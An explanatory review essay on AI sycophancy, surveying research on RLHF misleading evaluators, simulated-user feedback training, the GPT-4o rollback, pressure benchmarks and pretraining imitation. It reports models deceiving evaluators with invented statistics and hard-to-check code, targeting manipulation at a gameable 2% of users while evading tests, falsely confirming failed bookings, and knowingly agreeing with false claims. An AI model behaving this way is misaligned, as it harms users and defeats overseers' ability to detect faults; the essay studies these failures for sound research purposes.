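Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. For programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to programs that didn't work. In the first set-up, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss between the two answers.

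The trained models' mistakes had become harder to spot. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were consistent, and some contained invented statistics that evaluators found authoritative. Incorrect programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students evaluating them relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The program written before RLHF passed 58% of the full set but failed at least one of its evaluator's tests.

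Whether reinforcement learning has this effect depends on the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and people mistook their remaining wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

The evaluators in this study had no part in the training. A reward model or a pair of tests supplied the reward, and outputs that scored well also persuaded the evaluators. That supports the selection reading, but it also fits the rule-of-thumb reading well, since quoting figures and writing dense code are habits that could earn reward even if the model had no concept of a judge. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the tests people would write, but a model trained to pass two simple tests will tend to pass other simple tests even without predicting them.

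The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. This one did little better than chance on these errors, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected faults deliberately planted in another model's code. Perhaps the model had no internal sign that its output was wrong, or the probe was detecting the wrong sign.

The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had limited time. People with more time or better tools might not have been misled. Wen and colleagues did not test how the results change with more or less capable evaluators.

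### When a few users reward harm

A model trained on its users' feedback may have a lot of information about the person who will rate it, while a model trained on paid workers' ratings usually has none. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied how training could lead a model to use such information.

The researchers simulated the users, in most experiments by having Llama 3 8B Instruct play a user and rate the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant, another copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a method that learns from individual responses marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle with new conversations.

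The assistant had been through safety training and was mostly harmless at first. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views. In another scenario, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.

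In those runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for something like therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy scenario with a mix of users, only some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

A little arithmetic explains why so few are enough. Let $q$ be the share of users who can be gamed. Suppose a harmful reply gains $g$ in reward with them and loses $l$ with everyone else, compared with a sound reply. If the model has to treat all users alike, harm pays only when

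$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l$$

With $q$ at 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. But a model that can tell the two groups apart can give the harmful reply only to users who reward it, and then the harmful reply increases its reward whenever $g$ is positive. The size of that group affects how quickly the model learns this, but not which policy earns the most reward.

Targeting also made the harm hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the assistant trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false confirmations in the booking scenario, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter missed more often.

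A language model played the users whose approval was the reward, and its prompt made some of them reward harm. The results show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Some scenarios were also artificial, such as a booking tool that consistently fails. The researchers argue that the result matters even if real users behave this way only occasionally, and the 2% experiment supports that claim.

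### A model of the user, or a learned cue?

Treating gullible users differently fits the represented-judge reading, in which the assistant works out who will approve of what, but a much simpler rule would produce the same behaviour. The assistant's input included a profile of the user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The assistant could have learned to give encouragement whenever it met such a description, without predicting anyone's reaction.

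One of Williams and colleagues' checks favours the simpler explanation. The assistant still learned to target gameable users when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible, so it could apparently use whatever distinguished them from other users.

Their reasoning experiment is more consistent with the assistant having a model of the user. The researchers asked the trained assistant to think in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had not done during training. It sometimes mentioned the traits that distinguished gameable users, and sometimes planned to manipulate those users. But it almost always justified the manipulation as being for the user's own good, and hardly ever mentioned approval. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning can be a justification for behaviour that has another cause.

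More recent assistants also respond to information about users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on claims that they should correct or at least push back on. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A previous conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly.

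A stranger's conversation also had an effect, though it should reveal little about what this particular user wants. Some of the effect must therefore come from a broader cue, perhaps that the exchange is personal. But the matching profile had the largest effect, so details about the user may matter as well.

A better test would make the cue conflict with the user's wishes, for example with a profile of a gullible, dependent person who gives high ratings only to advisers who contradict them. Only an assistant that predicts the user's ratings would start to disagree with this person.

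Even that would not be enough for approval-seeking in the strict sense. A good doctor also predicts how a patient will take bad news, but does so to help the patient, not to be liked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Less than six months after Williams and colleagues published their simulations, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on real users' feedback. It had released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

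In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

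The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Neither account gives results for a version trained without the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

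Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those reactions.

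By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of the model's behavior to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In this case the approval came from users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped train the model. The company then decided to release it because the test group reacted favorably. The episode is good evidence for the selection reading in a real product, although the explanation of the cause comes from the company itself. It reveals little about what the model had learned internally, because users would have made the same complaints whether the model had a general habit of agreeing or was estimating what each user wanted.

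The model flattered so many people that OpenAI recognised the problem within days. If it had learned to flatter only a vulnerable 2% of users, as in the simulations, the A/B tests would have looked just as good and far fewer users would have had reason to complain.

### Do people prefer the flatterer?

Training on users' ratings is a general risk only if users tend to rate sycophantic replies higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

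In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes.

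Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but didn't protect them from its influence. Participants often called the sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair". People who think a reply is impartial have no reason to mark it down for flattery, so asking users to rate honesty might not solve the problem.

However, the study compared two extremes. According to the preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither version weighed up the case, and it isn't surprising that people preferred the one that approved of their actions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral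 replies as approval.

In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

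Real users' votes sometimes also favor agreeable answers to invalid claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that, for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer to such claims won more often, by 2.3 points.

None of these studies trained a model on the ratings it collected. They support a premise of the selection reading, that users' approval can reward sycophancy, at least in personal matters.

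### Evidence that people also value accuracy

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found the opposite preference. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and how to update a belief given new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and some used no chatbot.

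The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were also less willing to use it again.

Talking to the ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial leanings on average, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. It made people's answers more accurate on questions with a right answer. Flattering advice can evidently contain enough information to change someone's mind.

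Comparing more than two levels of sycophancy makes the two results easier to reconcile. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. About 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others each used one for feedback on emails they had written.

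Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the one without special instructions. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

Together, these experiments suggest that approval rises as a chatbot becomes less critical, levels off when it is about as critical as an ordinary assistant, and may fall if it flatters too much. The subject probably matters too. Bad investment advice can cost the user money, whereas someone describing a quarrel may have no way to find out that the chatbot was wrong to take their side.

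If that is right, training on users' ratings shouldn't make models endlessly more sycophantic, but they could still settle at a bad level of sycophancy. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the models' answers to factual questions, the ordinary version was 59.6% accurate at the end and the accuracy-first version was 81.9% accurate. In an international survey cited in their paper, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other quality they wanted from AI, but the participants in this experiment rated the accuracy-first version lower.

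### How sycophantic are assistants in 2026?

How often models are sycophantic depends on the kind of sycophancy and on how hard the user pushes. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers later conceded to a critic of their methods that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", according to the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), which published an extract from the exchange in *Science*. One reason is that people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and would expect different amounts of support from each.

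*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well newer models resist sustained pressure to agree with a false claim. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions, 100 containing a false assumption and 100 containing a stereotype. Another language model played a user who firmly believed the false claim and gave a new argument for it after every reply, for up to 25 turns. A model counted as having collapsed only if it stated the claim as a general truth in its own voice.

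| Model | False assumption, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position even in its first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which could have affected its own result, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the rates within five turns are more relevant to ordinary conversations. Those for false assumptions are still high.

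Models appear less sycophantic in tests without such pressure. Anthropic rates its models for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Across roughly 4,000 automated investigations per model, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research and public discussion. A model could score well on this test and still give in during a long argument.

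Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy in newer ones, though the incentive might suggest one. Companies may be training against it, or users may already get about as much agreement as they want.

Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning that models wrote before giving in to the user, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, but the simulated user insisted that they weigh the cars. By the twelfth turn, the model's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and left the correction out.

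This means that many of the failures weren't due to ignorance. Tang and colleagues go further and suggest that the model chooses to please the user. That would fit the represented-judge reading, with the user as the judge, but a strong habit of giving in could also override a correct answer.

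## What drives a model trained only to predict text?

A model may learn to give in to users before preference training. Every assistant starts as a base model trained only to predict text, and people in that text often give in, apologise and flatter one another. Training on prediction alone might therefore produce some of the behaviour attributed to human ratings in the approval argument.

### Matching frequencies or maximising a score

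Suppose that in text comparable to some conversation, 30% of replies go along with the user's error and 70% correct it. Treat the choice as a single token, and let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to agreeing. Its average next-token loss is

$$L(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.3$. The best predictor agrees 30% of the time.

Now suppose that training instead scores the model's own answers, and that agreeing earns 0.01 more than correcting. The average reward rises linearly with $p$, so it is highest when the model always agrees.

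| Chance of agreeing | Average next-token loss | Average extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.0005 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.0030 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.0050 |
| 99% | 3.23 | 0.0099 |

The next-token loss penalises overconfidence. A model that gives corrections a 1% chance incurs a heavy loss in the seven cases out of ten where one appears. The reward has no such penalty, so the reward maximiser would never agree if correcting earned the extra 0.01 instead.

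Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that pure reward maximisation puts all of a model's probability on the top-scoring output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A lack of variety in a model's answers is therefore a sign of maximisation, whatever the reward measures.

With a KL penalty, the original frequencies continue to matter. In the example, the ideal model's chance of agreeing becomes

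$$p' = \frac{0.3\,e^{0.01/\beta}}{0.3\,e^{0.01/\beta} + 0.7}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The result is 32% at β = 0.1, 54% at β = 0.01 and almost 100% at β = 0.001. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, in which the original model supplies the prior and the reward acts as evidence. On their view, RLHF with a firm penalty adjusts a predictor and doesn't replace it with a maximiser. With a weak penalty, or none, as in the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, that description fits less well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single outcome to the average-reward objective itself, which the penalty merely opposes.

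Even the KL penalty discourages a model from dropping a type of reply less than the next-token loss does. A predictor that never agreed would incur an infinite loss the first time an agreeing reply appeared in the text. The KL penalty is averaged over the model's own outputs, so a model that never agreed would incur a penalty of only $\ln(1/0.7)$, or about 0.36, multiplied by β. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that the penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but lets a model abandon valid approaches and settle on a few shortcuts.

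### Nothing the model writes affects its score

The text used in pretraining is fixed. Whichever token the model rates most likely, its next prediction is based on the token the original writer used. Even if the model assigns a 90% probability to a compliment, nobody receives the compliment and the rest of the document stays the same.

*Simulators*, an influential essay on language models by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), bases much of its argument on the fact that pretraining never samples the model's output or evaluates what that output leads to. Pretraining therefore gives the model no reason to form preferences about the consequences of its output. It doesn't reward the model for pleasing a reader or for steering the text towards something easier to predict.

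During RLHF, by contrast, the model writes the whole response, so its opening sentence affects both what it writes next and the final score. If warm openings tend to lead to answers that raters like, training can reinforce them for that reason.

The difference should be visible in how models spread their answers. A model that matches frequencies should be calibrated, meaning that an answer it gives in 70% of samples should be right about 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining would produce this. If answers given in 70% of samples were right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making them slightly less probable. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that pretraining finds these improvements, which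 is plausible when the model can estimate from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

They tested the idea by drawing 50 answers to each question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, treating answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as the same answer. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. The base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. This is expected, since SFT keeps the next-token loss and DPO doesn't.

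Base models were also poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step on maths problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but they gave it too rarely. Before it starts reasoning, a model usually can't tell which answer it will reach, so it can't adjust its confidence in advance.

Good calibration on trivia doesn't amount to a drive towards truth. It depends on the correct answer being what usually follows in similar text.

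### A predictor can write for characters who have goals

Janus calls a base model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but don't have that person's aims. Similarly, a network can continue a speech by a tyrant or one by the tyrant's enemy without having either speaker's aims.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah credit earlier writers with related ideas, including Murray Shanahan and colleagues on role play (2023) and Jacob Andreas on agent models (2022). On the role-play view, when a chatbot says "I'd love to help," the wish to help belongs to the character the network is playing, so the line is poor evidence about the network itself. The term "role play" can suggest a performer with private motives, but janus argues that a network can play roles without any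 such performer behind them.

On the agent-model view, predicting text well requires estimating the writer's beliefs and intentions, because both shape what people write. Marks and colleagues give an example from the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The ending makes sense only given what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. To write it, the network has to represent David's ambition, but it has no stake in whether he gets the job.

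Goal-directed text can therefore come from a predictor that has no goal. If the prompt describes someone who wants something, the most probable next words are the ones that person would write. Each new word becomes part of the prompt, so a plan can build up over many pages. In an example from *Simulators*, a prompt casts the model as a smuggler who must move radioactive material across guarded borders, and the model works out whom to bribe and how to get a visa. If the prompt described a border guard, the same network would plan the search. Such plans can work if somebody carries them out, even though the network has no goal of its own.

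Better prediction doesn't make the characters a model writes better at getting what they want. If a weak chess player is about to blunder, the model should predict the blunder. Rewarding the model's own moves would instead push it towards winning.

This complicates the search for approval-seeking inside a network. Suppose a base model is continuing a play in which a courtier tells the king whatever he wants to hear. To write the courtier's lines well, the network has to estimate what will please the king. A researcher could find that estimate in the network, but it represents the judgment of a character in the play and stops influencing the text when the courtier leaves the stage. A representation of approval is therefore weaker evidence of approval-seeking than it seems, unless it also guides the model's answers when no character in the text is trying to please anyone.

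### Favouring probable wording over correct wording

Training only to predict text gives a model some drives, at least in the broad sense of stable tendencies. The best documented is a tendency to favour probable text, even in tasks with only one correct answer.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this pull toward probable text with simple ciphers and other tasks. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% when it was improbable. When GPT-4 reversed lists of words, its accuracy likewise fell from 97% for probable answers to 53% for improbable ones.

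The usual explanation is Bayesian. An estimate of the answer combines the evidence in the input with how common each candidate is:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

Imperfect decoding might favour a right but odd sentence over a wrong but ordinary one by 10 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in text, it still ends up 10 times as probable. More reliable decoding would reduce the error, because stronger evidence can outweigh the difference in how common the sentences are.

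Models also do better on familiar tasks. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is more than 100 times as common on the internet as one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher. When the same sentence was encoded with the 12-place cipher, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Nobody would prefer that answer to the right one. GPT-4 had already been through post-training, which evidently had not removed the tendency to do better on common tasks.

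Training for reasoning reduced this effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave several of the same tasks to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But it did about equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, and a gap reappeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. With acronyms, o1 was almost perfect on both versions but produced far more reasoning on the rare one.

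Newer models show a related weakness. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight recent models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models solved famous probability puzzles almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the puzzles.

One variant reversed the answer to the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and switching doors doubles the chance of winning the car. In the variant, the doors hide a valuable sheep, which the contestant wants, an ordinary sheep and a car. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens the door with the ordinary one. The host is certain to do this if the contestant has picked the valuable sheep, but only half as likely to if they have picked the car, so staying wins two times out of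 three. Several models gave the classic advice to switch.

This set of puzzles was small, and the best models sometimes recognised the disguised originals. The experiment also measured familiarity with a problem rather than the probability of particular wording. But it shows that models far stronger than GPT-4 can still give a well-known answer instead of the right one.

Inputs that contain no answer allow a cleaner measurement. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models which of 26 shifts had produced a string of random letters. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model consistently favoured some, and the favourites differed between models.

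The same effect could occur in conversation. After a user objects, "You're right, I apologise for the confusion" is a very common kind of reply, and once the model has written that, a changed answer is the natural continuation. A model might therefore abandon a correct answer without estimating what the user would like.

### How imitation could produce agreeable replies

The 30% in the earlier example was an average over many kinds of text. Suppose that replies go along with a mistake 15% of the time in forum arguments and 60% of the time in customer-service chats. A base model that can't tell which of the two it is continuing, and assigns a two-thirds probability to the forum, should agree 30% of the time. If the next line thanks the user for getting in touch, a customer-service chat becomes more likely than a forum, and the rate of agreement moves towards 60%. This happens without any reward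 for agreement or any change to the model's parameters.

Developers use this effect. Marks and colleagues describe how a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt frames the text as a dialogue with a helpful AI, for instance by including fourteen earlier conversations in which the assistant behaves well. Helpful speakers in human writing also tend to be courteous, and courteous people often let mistakes pass, so a prompt written to elicit help could also elicit some deference.

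Recent pretraining data also includes published conversations with earlier chatbots, which give a model a more direct example to imitate. Marks and colleagues report that information about these chatbots appears to influence the characters that current assistants take on. If human ratings made an older chatbot flattering, a new base model can learn to flatter by imitating it, without being trained on ratings itself. People also choose which conversations to publish, and may favour the ones they liked.

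For the same reason, an agreeable base model doesn't refute the approval argument. It might have learned to be agreeable from text by polite people or from text by earlier models that had preference training. Researchers can tell these sources apart only if they know what the pretraining data contained, and most developers don't disclose that.

### Could a good enough predictor acquire aims of its own?

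The main objection to the simulator view is that we can learn little from a low loss about what goes on inside a network. Two networks could have the same loss even if one simply predicts and the other predicts well because this serves an aim it contains, such as keeping its prediction errors low. A highly capable predictor also has to simulate people who plan, so it already has the machinery for pursuing an aim. A popular image for this worry is the "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the friendly assistant as a mask.

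Janus replies that an agent that valued correct prediction should try to make text more predictable, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Pretraining never rewards any of this, because the model's output has no effect on what it sees next. Nothing in the training therefore requires us to assume that the model contains an inner agent.

The reply shows that pretraining doesn't select for such aims, but it doesn't rule them out. *Simulators* limits its claim to networks that have really learned the prediction objective. If an aim never changed a prediction during training, training would neither select against it nor preserve the machinery behind it.

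In an experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the model was asked for a simple calculation about dice or a script for poisoning a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with the result that led to the dice task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, the base model typically gave each side of the coin a probability of about 50%.

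The base model predicted the coin, while the post-trained model's prediction leaned towards a task that its Assistant prefers. The base model may still have other preferences, since it has no particular reason to share the Assistant's. But the result is what we would expect if pretraining leaves a network indifferent to how the story turns out. It also suggests that later training can weaken that indifference, even in text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

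Another objection is that a model can influence its training data over several training runs, even though it can't within a single run. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds an excellent way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If the next model contains the computation that produced the explanation, training reinforces it. Over many generations, this would favour computations that make the world's text more like their own output, even if the models are rewarded only for prediction.

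The loop seems real, but it is slow and indirect. A model gets no more credit for predicting its predecessor's phrases than for predicting anyone else's, and a phrase has to spread widely before it makes much difference. As in the selection reading of approval, no model has to represent influence as a goal. But people are more likely to pass on text they enjoy, so the loop weakens the claim that prediction is entirely free of pressure to please.

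### Where prediction and approval lead to different behaviour

Both accounts can explain why a model agrees with a mistaken user, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish them. How often the model agrees across many samples is more informative. If it is only predicting, it should agree about as often as writers do in comparable text, whereas optimisation for approval should push it towards whichever answer scores higher. Near-unanimous agreement on a question that divides human writers would be evidence of optimisation for reward, although the reward could have been for something other than approval.

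Cases where common wording differs from wording people like also help separate imitation from approval-seeking. Prediction favours stock phrases even when they irritate readers. Approval favours pleasing answers, however unusual, so if a model regularly gives replies that are rare in human text but score highly with its raters, imitation is a poor explanation.

Another test is to put the same false claim into a polite help-desk chat and a hostile cross-examination, while the training raters' tastes stay the same. A model that imitates text should agree with the claim much more at the help desk. A model that works from an estimate of its raters should vary less, unless it expects them to judge the two settings differently. Describing the rater in the prompt would spoil the comparison, because a pure predictor can also use the description, having learned from stories in which people adapt to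 those who judge them. It would be more revealing if a model followed the tastes of raters whom neither the prompt nor the pretraining text mentions, since it could have learned those tastes only from their scores.

Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong answer to their probability problems. The wrong answer alone lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the models' normal performance. A wrong answer with a justification invented by the researchers lowered it by 7%, and one with a mistaken solution written by another model lowered it by 34%. The user endorsed the wrong answer in all three versions, so a model driven only to please the user had much the same reason to agree each time. The plausibility of the argument evidently made a large difference, which fits prediction or ordinary persuasion better than a simple drive to please. However, a model inclined to agree might also do so more readily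 when a plausible argument gives it an excuse.

The most direct comparison is to ask a base model and the checkpoints trained from it the same questions in the same dialogue format. If agreement with the user comes from imitation, the base model should already show it when the prompt resembles a chat with an assistant. If it comes from seeking human approval, it should increase during preference training, and the increase should depend on which answers the raters preferred.

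## At which stage of training does sycophancy appear?

If preference training causes sycophancy, models should agree with users more after that stage than before it. Early attempts to check this gave contradictory results, and outsiders couldn't resolve the contradiction because the companies didn't publish their training data or most of their intermediate models. In 2026, several teams repeated the comparison on open models, whose developers release a checkpoint after each stage. Sycophancy rose at different stages, and sometimes fell, depending on the test and the training data.

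### Were early base models already sycophantic?

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In each prompt, an invented user revealed their views in a short biography, then asked a two-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about half the time.

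Larger models matched the user's stated view much more often, but the number of RLHF steps made little difference. Models with no RLHF were about as sycophantic as those trained with it. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn sycophancy from online discussions between people with similar views.

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist found the result odd because the prompt contained no information about the assistant's opinions, so a well-calibrated predictor should have been unsure whether the assistant shared the user's view. In 2023, nostalgebraist reported that OpenAI's base models sided with the user between 48% and 57% of the time on the questions about language research, while text-davinci-002 did so 95% of the time and text-davinci-003 93%.

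OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. It trained text-davinci-002 only to imitate answers that people had written and model answers that people had given the top score, so human approval could have shaped this model too. But text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training and sided with the user only 60% of the time.

Ethan Perez told nostalgebraist that the models in Anthropic's paper had not gone through the first step of an earlier Anthropic recipe. That step tuned the base model to behave as if every prompt opened with fourteen conversations featuring a polite, helpful assistant. Such tuning might well have taught a model to agree with users, so Perez's account counts against a later suggestion that Anthropic got its result because the model with zero RLHF steps wasn't a true base model. Perez added that the prompt labelled the speakers only "Human" and "Assistant"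 and didn't specify what kind of assistant was answering. Differences in the two companies' pretraining data may have led their base models to answer as different kinds of assistant.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the same kinds of questions to Google's PaLM models with 8 to 540 billion parameters and found a third pattern. Larger base models agreed with the user more, and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased agreement at every size. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26% more often than its base model.

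This tuning used no preference data. Wei and colleagues suspected it had taught the models to follow instructions without teaching them that a user's opinion isn't an instruction. The tuned models even agreed that 1 + 1 = 956446 when the user claimed to believe it, although all but the smallest model almost always rejected such sums when the user gave no opinion. Sycophancy can therefore appear without preference training, though such training could still add to it.

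### Three tests at every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) follows three open models through training: SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, Olmo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's base model Llama 3.1. SmolLM3's preference training uses a close variant of DPO. The other two models use DPO itself and then go through RLVR.

The factual test used 1,000 maths and medical questions. When a model answered correctly, a simulated user asserted a particular wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented paper. In half the trials, the user made this claim in a new conversation, just before the question. The score is the share of trials in which the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

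The opinion test reused the biographies and questions from Perez and colleagues. For the social test, the models responded to requests for advice, Reddit posts and statements containing assumptions. The score combines how often the models validated the user emotionally, avoided giving direct guidance and accepted the user's assumptions. Other language models judged the responses in all three tests.

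| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Factual | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
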